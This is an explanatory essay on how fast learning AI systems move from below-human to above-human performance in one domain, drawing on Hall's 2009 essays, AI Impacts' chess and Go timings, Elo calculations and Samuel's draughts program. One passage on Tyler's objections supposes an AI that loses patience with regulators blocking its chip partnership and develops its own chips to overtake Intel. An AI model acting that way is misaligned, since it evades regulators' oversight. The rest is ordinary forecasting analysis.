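# From below human to above human performance: how quickly a system that learns one domain passes the experts

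## What the claim says and how the time is measured

Computer programs play chess, Go and draughts better than any human. In other domains, such as driving, people still disagree about whether machines have reached that level. Where programs did surpass humans, the early ones performed no better than a human novice, so the state of the art at some point crossed the full range of human ability. How long that takes matters to anyone trying to predict when a system that is mediocre today will beat the experts.

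One view is that a system able to learn a single domain takes very little time to go from below the human level in that domain to above it. On this view, the system passes through the range of expert human ability as it improves, and nothing about that range makes progress stop there.

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, made a similar argument in 2009. The vocabulary comes from a book he published in 2007.

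### Hall's scale

In *Kinds of Minds*, the fifteenth chapter of *Beyond AI* (2007), Hall used Greek prefixes to name the levels that AI might go through. Hypohuman AI is below the range of human ability. Hall put most of the AI of his day in this category, along with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which also fit a second meaning of *hypo*, "under someone's rule". Diahuman AI, from the word for "through" or "across", is AI whose abilities are crossing the human range. Epihuman AI is just above the most capable individual humans and still continuous with them. Hall suggested imagining the ten smartest people one knows, without their egos and each copied a hundred times, so that a thousand people work on one project.

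Hyperhuman AI is much further out. Hall imagined it as a thousand tightly integrated epihuman AIs that together could outperform the whole human scientific community at any task. He gave different numbers in *Singularity, part 5*, an essay for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology and other future technologies. There, he described a hyperhuman brain as one made of 100,000 high-end human equivalents, each running 100 times faster than a biological human. He added that even this brain would understand nothing that those same humans could not have understood in principle, given enough centuries.

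(Two further terms in the chapter, parahuman and allohuman, describe how closely an AI resembles or works with people. They leave its level open.)

The claim concerns AI as a whole. Hall called diahuman a phase of AI development and applied the word to individual systems only by extension. He avoided the phrase "human-equivalent" because different abilities reach human level at different times. In 2007, AI was already above the human range in chess but still below it in reading and writing. Placing such uneven abilities on a single scale is partly a matter of judgment, and Hall's own placement varied. In the book he held that AI was entering the early diahuman phase, but in a later essay, the Foresight Institute's *AI*, he called all existing AI "distinctly hypohuman", including chess computers.

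Hall also did not expect the whole field to pass through the human range quickly. His estimate in the Foresight Institute's *More on the AI takeover* was "at least a decade, maybe two". A person can believe, as Hall did, that AI in general will take many years to go from the level of the dullest human to that of the brightest, and also believe that a system learning one domain will do it fast. Evidence about chess bears on the second belief and only loosely on the first.

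### One domain at a time

Another reason to treat domains separately is that a graph of "intelligence" against time makes sense only if intelligence has a linear order, so that any system is above, below or level with any other. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, makes this point while criticising the linear picture. The difficulty is smaller within one domain. Chess players, for example, have an order of strength that nearly everyone accepts, and a program can be ranked in it.

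The human range is the span of performance in one domain from a human beginner to the best human. A crossing is AI's progress in that domain from beginner level to reliably above the best human. "Hyperhuman" must have a weaker sense here than Hall gave it. A program far above every human player is hyperhuman at chess, even if it cannot read a newspaper, let alone outdo a scientific community.

Both ends of the range need a decision. AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence on the pace of AI progress, points out in AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* that for most tasks human performance goes all the way down to the worst possible, since a person in a coma will fail at almost anything. Taken literally, no program could ever be below the human range. "Beginner" is therefore a convention: someone healthy who knows the rules and little more. (How wide the range is compared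 with the space beneath it is a separate dispute.)

The best human performance improves over time, in chess partly because of machines. Magnus Carlsen, who has the highest human rating on record, has called a chess program his hero. The crossing can come later if it is defined as the machine beating the best human of all time rather than the reigning champion.

### Learning, as opposed to programming

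The claim covers only systems that learn, which excludes a good part of the history of AI. Hall distinguished learning from programming in the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement — how soon?*. He thought that programmers, with enough effort, could already make a machine do most of the things a person can do. He considered building a machine that learns a task by itself a much harder problem, which researchers were only beginning to take seriously. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is a poor example of a system that learned to surpass the experts, because its strength came mainly from very fast search and chess knowledge that its makers put in.

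Imitation learning means training a system to reproduce recorded human choices, such as the moves strong players made in a given position or the way a driver turned the wheel at a bend. Hall thought AI would climb from the bottom of the human range by imitation. In the Foresight Institute's *AI summing up*, he gave the example of a machine that watches a lot of sweeping and then works out how to sweep a new room. A machine that only repeats the strokes it saw, in the room where it saw them, has made little progress.

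Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a reward when the outcome is good, and becomes more likely to act that way again. It can learn without human examples, but it needs a way to score the outcome and a great many attempts.

Self-play supplies those attempts in games. The program plays against copies of itself and learns from the games, so its opponent improves at the same rate as it does. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess this way. The University of Notre Dame reports that AlphaZero started with only the rules and, according to its makers, overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after four hours of training. Designers can also combine the methods, starting with imitation and moving to self-play once the system plays decently.

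### Forty years, five years or three days

Chess programs had needed about half a century to get from beginner level to above the best human. That figure and the four hours, which seem to support the claim strongly, are both fair descriptions of how long machines took. They measure different things, so it helps to have a separate name for each.

Field time is the number of calendar years from the first program at beginner level to the first one reliably above the best human. Method time is also measured in calendar years and ends at the same point, but it starts with the first use of the successful method in that domain. Training time is the number of hours or days from the start of one system's training until it passes the best human.

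Tarn is an imaginary board game. In 1980 a hobbyist writes the first program that plays as well as a person who learned the rules last week. Over the next thirty-five years programmers add rules of thumb by hand and buy faster computers, and their programs reach the level of a good club player. In 2015 a research group uses self-play to train a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values set by training). The first versions are weak, and the group spends several years finding out why. In 2020 a new version beats the world champion so regularly that nobody disputes that it is stronger. This version started from random moves and passed the champion's level on the third day of training.

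The field time for Tarn is 40 years, the method time is 5 years and the training time is 3 days. A newspaper could report any of these as the time AI took to master the game.

Each figure has a different weakness. Field time includes years when hardly anyone was working on Tarn and years when computers were too slow for an idea that already existed. Method time depends on what counts as the same method. If somebody had trained a small neural network on Tarn in 1995 and given up, a historian could reasonably start the count there and get 25 years.

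Spending more on processors shortens training time. Three days on a thousand processors is 3,000 processor-days, or a little over eight years on a single processor. The time for the final run also leaves out the failed runs and the years of design that made it so short.

The claim is about the training time of a system that can already learn the domain. Field time mostly measures how long people took to build such a system. A field time of forty years is therefore compatible with the claim, and the long history of computer chess, which critics cite against it, does not contradict it.

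But a system has a training time in this sense only if it passed the best human. If another system stalls halfway, a defender of the claim can always reply that it was not really able to learn the domain, so no stalled system could count as evidence against the claim. Method time is a useful check because the count starts before anyone knows the outcome. If a learning method enters a domain and is still short of the experts twenty years later, its method time is long and still growing, whether or not people decide it was able to learn the domain. Method time is also more useful to forecasters, who usually have a method that works up to a point and need to know how much longer it will take.

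### Measuring strength with Elo ratings

Much of the evidence comes from games, where there is a good measure of how strong a player is. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the rating system that chess federations use. Every player has a number. The difference *d* between two players' numbers gives the score *E* that the first player should expect per game, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss:

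E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead raises this to about 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to about 0.91, or ten points won for every one lost. The expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings, and differences add up. If Anna is rated 200 points above Ben and Ben is rated 200 above Carla, Anna should win ten points for every one she loses to Carla, even if they have never played each other.

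The formula also works backwards, from a result to a lead:

d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

Suppose a program scores 98.8% against a champion. The ratio of its score to the champion's is 0.988 to 0.012, or about 82.3. The base-10 logarithm of 82.3 is about 1.916, and multiplying that by 400 gives a lead of about 766 rating points. Leads calculated from such lopsided scores are unreliable because a small change in the score changes the lead a lot. A score of 99.4% would give a lead of about 888 rating points, although over a hundred games it is only 0.6 game points higher.

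Chess ratings show what "just above" and "far above" the best human mean in one domain. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 in 2006, when the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. A lead of 51 points gives an expected score of about 57%, so Rybka was epihuman at chess. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, which is 676 points above Carlsen's record of 2882. That lead gives an expected score of about 98%, which is hyperhuman by any reasonable definition.

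These percentages are uncertain because a rating reflects results against a particular pool of opponents. The machine ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, and the human ratings come from tournaments between people. If the two scales have diverged, the percentages are wrong. A fair amount of divergence would not erase a lead of 676 points, but it might erase a lead of 51.

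### How AI Impacts timed the crossings

AI Impacts has worked out field times for a number of domains. Its index page, *Range of human performance*, lists chess, Go, English draughts, the video game StarCraft and the detection of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. For each domain, AI Impacts chose one level of performance for a human beginner and another for the best human. The field time is the number of years between a program first reaching the lower level and a program first exceeding the higher one. Where it could, AI Impacts also timed the stretch from the first attempt to beginner level, and the progress machines made beyond the best human.

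For chess, AI Impacts put the beginner at an Elo rating of 800 and the best human at 2882. The starting year, 1957, comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who does not seem to have given a source. A diagram by L. Stephen Coles, also without sources, shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. AI Impacts used Moravec's date because he seemed more reliable and because it wanted to err on the side of a narrow human range. That choice shortens the crossing and so, if anything, favours the claim that crossings are quick.

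The end year is 2006, when Rybka's rating passed that of every human, past or present. That rating also exceeds Carlsen's later record. AI Impacts did not use 1997, the year most people remember, because Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov did not show that it had the higher rating. One match is a small sample, and one of two equally strong players can easily win over a handful of games by chance.

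Other choices are also defensible, and they change the answer considerably. AI Impacts quotes a rating of 1500 for the average player. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the Swedish list begins in 1984 with a program rated 1631, so machines had passed that level by 1984 at the latest.

| Start of the count | End of the count | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner, 800 points (Moravec's diagram, 1957) | Machine rating above every human rating (2006) | 49 |
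| Beginner, 800 points (Moravec's diagram, 1957) | Deep Blue wins its match with Kasparov (1997) | 40 |
| Machine above 1000 points (Coles's diagram, about 1950) | Machine rating above every human rating (2006) | about 56 |
| Average player, 1500 points (1984 at the latest) | Machine rating above every human rating (2006) | at least 22 |

The last row matters most for everyday talk about "human-level" AI. If that phrase means the level of an average player, chess programs reached it by 1984, then took another two decades or more to go from average to best. The date for surpassing the best players shifts by nine years depending on whether the standard is winning one match or being reliably superior. Sources that use rating lists also differ slightly. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* has the program Shredder 9 surpassing human players in 2005, a year before AI Impacts' date.

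The record for Go is less complete. Grades run from 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then up through the amateur and professional dan grades to at least 9 dan professional. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) could establish only that programs were better than beginners by 1987, because early programs did not play in tournaments and had no ratings. She therefore gives thirty years as a lower bound for the crossing.

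Grace inferred her end date from the results of two versions of DeepMind's program AlphaGo. In May 2017, one version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, in a three-game match. Grace did not accept three games as proof, but in October DeepMind revealed a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 of 100 games. She reasoned that if the May version could be expected to beat Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, the new one should beat him in more than half.

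The two percentages match because, under the Elo formula, a score of 89% is a lead of about 363 points and a score of 11% is a deficit of about 363, which cancel out. The argument assumes that strength adds up in this way across programs and people, but a program that has learned to beat its predecessor may not gain as much against a human. Here the assumption could be quite inaccurate without undermining the argument, since a program that had just won a match against Ke Jie was very unlikely to lose to him eight times out of nine.

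Outside such games, the best human is harder to identify, and the end points vary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar for an advanced general system at the 99th percentile of skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is short of the best person alive. In its summaries, AI Impacts (2020) measures the time for image classification from untrained to trained human performance, and another of its measurements stops at a high professional level. Those times cover only part of the crossing and exclude the years from there to reliably beating the best human.

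## Hall's argument of 2009

In early 2009 Hall wrote six essays for the Foresight Institute on the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI starts to advance so fast that nobody can foresee the result. He expected AI to transform the economy but doubted that the future was so hard to foresee. In the fifth essay he argued that an AI able to improve itself would advance much as science does, only faster.

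Hall's argument is about AI as a whole. In the two essays most relevant to speed, the fourth and fifth, he does not claim that a system learning a single domain will soon pass the experts in it. A reader can derive that claim from remarks in several of his texts, but only by adding premises that he left unstated and might have rejected.

### Machines that ran out of steam

Hall (2007) had already examined self-improvement in *Self-improving AI*, which began with a proposal that Alan Turing made in 1950. Turing estimated that about sixty programmers could write an intelligent program directly in fifty years. He suggested programming something like a child's mind instead, and then teaching it. Bringing up a child takes some part of an adult's time for twenty years, so teaching would take less than 1% of the 3,000 years of work that the direct method requires.

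In Hall's view, AI researchers had mostly taken the direct route, and those who tried to build learners had failed for half a century. Programs that learned from experience did so only within an area their designers had fixed in advance, and general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which came closest to what people wanted, worked well at first and then stopped making progress. Sceptics concluded that no machine could keep improving itself without limit, and they called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy".

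This record is less discouraging for a single domain. A program that only has to play chess doesn't need to be able to learn anything else, but it matters if the program stops improving at chess.

One of the sceptics' arguments is that a learner fast enough to be useful will be narrow. Every learner has an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that it brings to its data, and strong assumptions let it learn quickly but restrict what it can learn. Within one domain that is a good trade. But Hall also reported that a strongly biased learner is more likely to get stuck at a local maximum, a solution that no small change improves although much better ones exist elsewhere. The same assumptions could take a program past beginners in a day and then keep it below the experts permanently.

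Hall wanted to know whether a program that reaches some level of ability can improve itself without limit. He called this property universality. A chimpanzee can learn, but it will never build an artificial chimpanzee mind. Humans might face a similar limit one step higher. They could build an AI equal to themselves, which could then produce more AIs of the same level but never a better one.

Hall decided that universality was possible, chiefly because science has it. Any one person forgets, ages and dies, and may become too set in a way of thinking. The scientific community has none of these limits, and Hall saw no upper bound on what it can learn in the long run. He drew a similar lesson from evolution. Each new structure that evolution builds increases the number of possible next structures to search, so by the sceptics' reasoning evolution should have stopped at single-celled life.

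Hall thought the average human mind might fall just short of universality. He estimated that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140 and noted that roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers. He asked, without answering, whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would only get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially.

### Smarter, or only faster

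The 2009 essay in the Foresight Institute series takes up the same material to answer people who expect AIs to stand to humans as humans stand to dogs. A pack of dogs would not discover relativity however long it tried. Hall's case against the comparison runs roughly as follows:

1. Every AI system that tries to learn has so far hit a ceiling.
2. Evolution and science have not, because what they have already found helps them find more.
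3. In both, the population improves while its members stay much the same. A scientist's IQ is stable over a lifetime, but better instruments and ideas spread from one scientist to the others.
4. There may be a minimum level of intelligence for taking part. (John von Neumann, the mathematician, believed in a critical level of complexity above which machines could build machines more complex than themselves.)
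5. Some arrangement of intelligent humans, running fast enough, could simulate any intelligence that humans can program and a computer can run.
6. So a self-improving AI will look a lot like the scientific community and run faster.

Hall summed this up with a graph of how knowledge and capabilities would have grown in a purely human future. He suggested that AI would leave the line as it is and change the dates on the horizontal axis. He allowed one exception, which was that people who knew how to build a formal system with common sense might also run their companies and governments better, and that could change the course of events as well as its speed.

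The fifth premise is true but too weak to support this conclusion. Given enough time, a million clerks with pencils could work through every calculation of a chess program and arrive at its moves without needing to understand why the moves were good. People's ability to simulate a program step by step therefore does not show that the program works the way a community of scientists does, or that it will make the same discoveries in the same order.

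To get the unchanged graph, Hall must also assume, though he does not say so, that AIs would follow the path human science would have taken and that every part of research would speed up by about the same factor. If thinking became a thousand times faster and growing a bacterial culture did not, subjects that depend mostly on thought would advance more quickly than the rest, and the line would change shape.

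Hall's argument also raises a difficulty for the claim about the human range. He distinguished IQ from the knowledge and sophistication of the scientific community, and he expected AIs to improve along the second scale. On that scale, nothing special happens when a machine becomes cleverer than any person. But if he was right that taking part in that community requires a minimum intelligence, and that many people fall below it, then the human range does contain a special point, below which an AI would depend on human programmers for its progress.

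### Building the claim about one domain

A system learning chess or sweeping does not have to be universal to go from below human to above human performance in that one activity, and some of what Hall wrote suggests that it could do so quickly. The argument below is a reconstruction. Hall's texts contain the first four premises, though he did not combine them for this purpose, and the last two are additions.

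1. A machine can climb into the human range by imitating people.
2. Once a machine has learned a skill, copying the skill is cheap.
3. Ten years after software reaches human level, the same software on hardware of the same price will run 1,000 times as fast.
4. As AIs begin to cross the human range, they attract investment, and progress accelerates.
5. (Unstated) The learning method keeps working all the way from the beginner's level to beyond the best human's.
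6. (Unstated) The machine can practise as fast as it can think.

The premise about imitation comes from the Foresight Institute essay that sums up Hall's views on AI, and the remark about cheap copying comes from his Foresight Institute post on how soon machines might let people retire. In that post, he expected the 2020s to bring both cheap, narrow AIs for work such as housekeeping and driving and more expensive ones that could form new concepts. Cheap copying means that only one machine has to learn, though it does not make that machine learn any faster.

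The thousandfold figure comes from the 2007 paper and has the most striking consequences. Hall calculated that a human-level AI sped up in this way could take a college course in ten minutes, write a researched book in two or three hours and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. These figures hang together, since two weeks multiplied by 1,000 is about 38 years. (His claim that it could read an average book in one second does not fit so well. A thousand seconds is less than 17 minutes, and most readers need hours.)

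He also wrote that a human needs about a decade to become really expert in a field. A thousandth of a decade is 3.65 days. Hall did not make this calculation, but it is the closest we can get from his numbers to a training time for passing through the range of expert ability.

The factor of 1,000 comes from assuming that the speed available for a given price doubles every year, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially, is more often stated with a doubling time of eighteen months or two years. Over a decade those rates give factors of about 100 and 32, which would still shrink the expert's ten years to about five weeks or four months.

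In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4*, Hall predicted that resources for AI would increase during the 2010s as robotics and "smart systems" became more useful, and that cheaper computers would let many more people experiment. More money and more experimenters mainly shorten field time, and a field could accelerate in this way even if every system in it learned slowly.

Hall's argument depends mostly on an unstated premise about how the machine learns, and his own writing gives reasons to doubt it. Imitation explains how a machine might come to sweep as well as the people it watches, but not how it would come to sweep better, since even a perfect copy of an expert only matches the expert. Hall thought an AI that could only imitate or be taught would already be useful, but in his Foresight Institute essay on how close AI was, he said it would have a "glass ceiling" over the kinds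 of thing it could learn. He added that quite a few people have one too.

The other gap in the argument is practice speed. The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap Meeting* includes a guess that a 10-year-old who spent a week practising in various homes could then make coffee in the vast majority of homes. A thousandth of a week is about ten minutes, but no machine can do a week of coffee-making in that time, because water takes just as long to boil. Tim Tyler's critical essay *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, from around 2011, points out that experiments in the real world take time, whereas a program learning Go can experiment in a synthetic world. The reconstructed argument is therefore much stronger for games and other tasks that a computer can simulate well than for housework.

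Another of Hall's ideas would make a sudden crossing more likely. In the post on how soon retirement might come, he asked whether AI would arrive gradually, as fast as cheaper processing power allowed, or whether someone would discover the "secret sauce" when hardware was already plentiful. In the second case, called a hardware overhang, the first good learning program would have far more computing power available than it needed from the day it was written.

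Hall expected affordable hardware by 2020 and treated 2029 as a likely upper bound for the software, though he thought it would come sooner. If the software had taken until 2029, nine more doublings at his rate would have made the same computing power about 500 times cheaper. People watching such a program would see a long period in which nothing seemed to work, then a quick move from below human to above human performance.

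### Why AI as a whole could still be slow

Suppose AI has to master twenty domains, each crossing takes one year, and researchers find a method for a new domain every two years. The first crossing ends after one year and the twentieth after 39, so AI takes nearly four decades to pass humans in all twenty domains, even though each crossing is fast. It takes this long because people need two years to work out how to build each new learner.

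The example fits the divide that Hall described in 2007. If programs that learn well cannot learn outside an area fixed in advance, humans must do new work for each area, and success in one does little to help with the next. A system that could learn any domain would not have to wait for that work. Hall called the method for building such a system the "secret trick" of AI and, in the fourth essay of the Foresight Institute series, admitted that researchers did not know what it was.

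Even after machines have passed people in many domains, the remaining ones can hold everything back. Hall discussed this in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 1*, where he took up an argument by the economist Robin Hanson. If a business uses computer-controlled lathes, a halving of computer prices helps it very little, because it still has to pay for the lathe, the floor space and the power. Hall compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule about running programs on many processors. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes *S* times faster:

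S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If only half of a job speeds up, the whole job can go at most twice as fast, even if that half takes no time. If nine tenths of the work becomes 1,000 times faster, the job goes only about 9.9 times faster. Hall applied this rule to the economy, but it also holds for research. That is a problem for his graph with the changed dates, because only research with no slow part goes 1,000 times faster.

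Hall gave a further reason in the Foresight Institute's *The heavily-loaded takeoff*. His computer in 2009 had a million times the raw computing power of the small computers he had used around 1980, but it did not make him a million times as productive. He guessed that his 1980 text editor had given him at least 10% of the value of the later one while using about a hundred-thousandth of the instructions. People put computing power to its most valuable uses first, and Hall expected the same of AI. He thought the "really weird stuff" would come only after mid-century.

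This last argument concerns how much people gain from better machines, so it has little bearing on how soon a machine becomes better than people. A chess program far above the best human may be hardly more useful to an amateur than one just above, but it is still a much stronger player.

Hall had more specific reasons for thinking that self-improvement would start slowly. In 2007 he wrote that even a complete theory of the mind would take years to turn into software, and that early versions would be incomplete and full of bugs. Automatic programming was among the least developed parts of AI, so he expected the first human-level AIs to do the work of secretaries and truck drivers. He thought unlimited feedback would not be possible until there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

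### Tyler's objections

Tyler agreed with the general spirit of Hall's conclusions but found many of the arguments for them unconvincing. He took the arguments from *Beyond AI* and Hall's 2008 paper "Engineering Utopia".

One of those arguments is that an AI has to earn its living, so it can spend only a small part of its resources on improving itself, and progress will therefore be relatively slow. Tyler answered that a superintelligent AI might have an income so large that a small part of it would still be an enormous research budget.

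Whether Hall or Tyler is right depends on what improvement costs. If the next improvement has a fixed price, a rich AI can soon afford it and Tyler's answer succeeds. But the price may rise in step with the AI's size and ability. Suppose an AI that invested all its earnings in self-improvement would become 50% more capable each year, and that growth is proportional to the share invested. An AI that invested 5% would then grow by 2.5% a year and, whatever its income, take 28 years to double its ability, compared with less than two years at full investment. Neither Hall nor Tyler had evidence about which kind of cost to expect.

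Hall also argued that an AI would do better to buy its chips than to design them, because Intel would be making progress in chip-building too. Tyler agreed that an AI would start by trading, but he imagined regulators blocking its partnership with Intel. The AI then loses patience, develops its own chips and overtakes the company. This is possible, but it requires an AI that is already better at chip design than a leading manufacturer, and Hall was describing one that is not.

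The objection about copying is stronger. Hall had written in *Beyond AI* that the first AI computer scientist would not speed up AI research much, because it would add only one scientist to a field already working on AI. Tyler replied that people could clone it. Hall himself remarked that copying is easy once a machine has learned something, which supports Tyler's objection.

In 2007 Hall could have answered that the hardware was too scarce. He thought then that only the top ten or so supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and that a machine like IBM's Blue Gene, working full time, would only approximate a normal human intelligence. By 2009 his own figures had largely undermined this answer. In the Foresight Institute post on timing, he estimated that a human-level AI would need 10 to 100 teraops (trillions of operations per second), at about $2,500 per teraop. The machine would therefore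 cost between $25,000 and $250,000, which he compared to the price of a car or a house. The estimate was uncertain, since *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006) gives a range of up to 10,000 teraops, and Hall had warned that early, badly optimised software would need more computing power than a mature version. Still, if prices fell a thousandfold per decade, an estimate 100 times too low would delay cheap copies by less than seven years.

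Hall's 2007 paper contains a better reply, although Hall did not direct it at Tyler. Hall argued that science gets unstuck because scientists have different biases, and a maverick is sometimes right where the orthodox are wrong. A thousand copies of one AI share the same biases, so they could do a lot of work and still all get stuck in the same place. This limits them less if someone can easily make the copies differ, for instance by training them on different material.

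Tyler responded similarly to Hall's observation that humans take years to mature and then about a decade to become expert. He thought that machines might mature faster and that people could copy them once they had. Hall's own thousandfold speed-up also suggests faster maturation. Tyler was more willing to accept that early AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers and would take years to develop, but he remarked that enthusiasts could place all of this before the takeoff. This part of the disagreement is therefore about when the takeoff starts.

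Tyler raised the same difficulty about takeoff in general. If a company such as Google builds the AI that takes off, the count could start with the company's founding, and Tyler reckoned that Google had been improving itself for 15 years when he wrote. It is also unclear when the count should stop. Training time avoids part of this problem because its start and end are better defined. Tyler expected machines to overtake people gradually, one domain at a time, and denied that there was any "human-level" intelligence for them to reach all at once. He also expected people to slow a system down if it improved too fast for its makers.

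### The forecasts for 2020

Hall returned to the timing in two undated Foresight Institute posts, one on how close AI was and a summary of his views that quotes it. In both, he treats 2020 as the end of the coming decade, which dates them to about 2009 or 2010. He claimed that the techniques already existed to build the equivalent of "a dull but functional human", which would run on one rack of servers. He thought nobody would build it yet, because combining all the necessary skills in one system would take a huge, coordinated project, and one more dull human was not worth the cost, but that the economics might look different by 2020. He expected robots to be usable in about ten years and skilful in about twenty.

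A reader, Alex Kilpatrick, objected that AI was nothing but clever programming and that its programs were useless even at the borders of the domains they were designed for. Hall largely agreed about the AI of the day, but in the Foresight Institute post that sums up his views, he added that a few people were trying to build general learners and that those efforts were "less than babies". He thought the speed of AI's advance would depend mainly on how much of the clever programming went into core learning rather than finished applications.

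He then forecast that in 2020 there would be no superintelligent AI, or even an AI that could educate itself by reading Wikipedia. He gave at least a 50% chance that there would be AIs that could learn something from a combination of imitation and careful verbal coaching.

Hall was right about superintelligence, but his forecast about Wikipedia looks too cautious. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned from a large body of text, including Wikipedia, and could answer many questions about its contents. But people chose the text and ran the training, so a strict reader could deny that GPT-3 had educated itself.

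The third forecast is easy to meet, because "learn something" could mean learning very little. GPT-3 could often do an unfamiliar task after a written instruction and a few worked examples, which is close to coaching and imitation, but it retained nothing once those examples were gone from its input. Hall's own example was more demanding, because the machine had to learn to sweep a new room without any preprogrammed knowledge of sweeping. Robots in 2020 were still learning much narrower tasks in laboratories.

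Hall seems to have misjudged the order in which machines would gain abilities. He expected them to learn physical chores from demonstrations before they could learn from an encyclopedia, and in 2007 he had expected them to work as truck drivers before they worked as programmers. Instead, AI systems learned to use text and write working code while robots still struggled with housework.

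## Draughts and backgammon

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that learned to play draughts (checkers). By his account, it needed only hours of practice to play better than he did, but it never caught up with the masters. In this it was a predecessor of Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko, which Hall gave as examples of learners that stopped making progress. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, wrote a program that learned backgammon by a method closely related to Samuel's. Within about two years it played almost as well as the best human players in the world.

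### How Samuel's program learned

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that looked ahead, normally by three moves and further if a capture was pending. It then scored every position it had reached with a formula:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each *x* is a measurable property of the position, such as the number of squares a side can move to or its control of the centre. Each *w* is a weight that sets how much that property counts. The program chose its move by working backwards from these scores, assuming that each side would pick its best move. This took up to about 30 seconds on an IBM 704 computer.

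Samuel supplied a list of 38 properties, of which the formula used 16 at a time. The program had to find out which of them mattered, how much, and even whether each was good or bad. Samuel himself fixed only the value of being ahead in pieces. For practice the program played both sides, under the names Alpha and Beta:

1. On its turn, Alpha scores the position on the board with its formula and saves the result.
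2. A move later, it scores the new position by looking ahead, which is more reliable than the formula alone.
3. It subtracts the old score from the new one. If the difference, which Samuel called delta, is positive, the old position was better than the formula indicated, so the properties that counted in its favour deserve more weight. If delta is negative, they deserve less.
4. For each property, the program keeps a running correlation between the sign of its contribution and the sign of delta, and sets the weights from these correlations.
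5. A property that keeps coming last goes to the bottom of a reserve list, and the next one on the list replaces it.
6. Beta keeps the same formula for the whole game. If Alpha wins, Beta takes over Alpha's formula. If Alpha collects three losses, the program sets its largest weight to zero, in case it is stuck at a local maximum.

Delta is based on the idea that a perfect formula would give a position the same score as looking ahead to the end of the game. But Samuel noticed that a useless formula, such as one that only counted the squares on the board, could also always give a delta of zero. The fixed value for pieces prevented this by tying the score to something that helps to win.

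Samuel's program played extremely poorly in the first seven of 28 test games. Some fairly good amateurs who tried it between the 15th and 21st games called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. It still could not win with two kings against one in a corner. The properties it weighted most heavily also kept changing, so Samuel made its adjustments more cautious and ran a second series, which was much steadier.

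Arthur Samuel wrote that his draughts program needed 8 or 10 hours of machine play to overtake him. At 30 seconds a move and an average of 68 moves a game, ten hours is about 18 games. However, he did not report a match against the program, and he later described himself as "not a very good checker player". The 8 or 10 hours is the time the program took to reach a modest amateur level, far below the best human players.

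Samuel also tried rote learning, in which the program stored positions with their scores and looked them up later. With some 53,000 positions on tape, the program opened well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. He rated this version above the average novice and estimated it would need at least twenty times as many positions to play the middle game significantly better.

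### Against the masters

In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, who helped write the later program Chinook, examined the game in a book excerpted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966. According to Chinook's analysis, the game was a draw until Nealey moved the last man off his back row. Samuel's program then made a blunder that would have let him draw, but he missed it.

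Nealey won the rematch, played by post, with one win and five draws. Samuel's 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reports that in a 1965 match against the world champion, Walter Hellman, the program lost four games by mail and drew one hurried game in person. In 1966 it lost all eight of its games against Hellman and his challenger, Derek Oldbury.

In that paper Samuel wrote that the program had learned quickly but soon reached a plateau because the list of properties a person had written for it was inadequate. The experts he consulted could not explain what they knew in a form he could program. He also thought it was a mistake to simply add up the properties, since the value of one often depends on another.

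To deal with the second fault he replaced the sum with "signature tables", which hold a separate value for each combination of a few properties. He also turned to imitation learning and trained the program on about 250,000 positions from recorded master games. As a measure of progress he took the legal alternatives to the master's move and counted those the program rated lower (*L*) and those it rated equal or higher (*H*):

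C = (L − H) / (L + H)

The old formula reached 0.26 after about 50,000 moves and stayed there for the next 130,000, while the tables levelled off at 0.48. This means the formula ranked the master's move above 63% of the alternatives, and the tables ranked it above 74%. Agreement with masters is an imperfect measure of strength, since a position may have several good moves. Still, the extra examples did not improve the old formula, and switching to the tables raised agreement at once. Samuel wrote that getting the program to invent its own properties was as far off as it had been in 1959.

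### Chinook

The win over Nealey led many people to conclude that computers had mastered draughts, and for more than 25 years most researchers worked on chess instead. As late as 1992, when Schaeffer asked why a Canadian funding body had turned down his application the year before, an official replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

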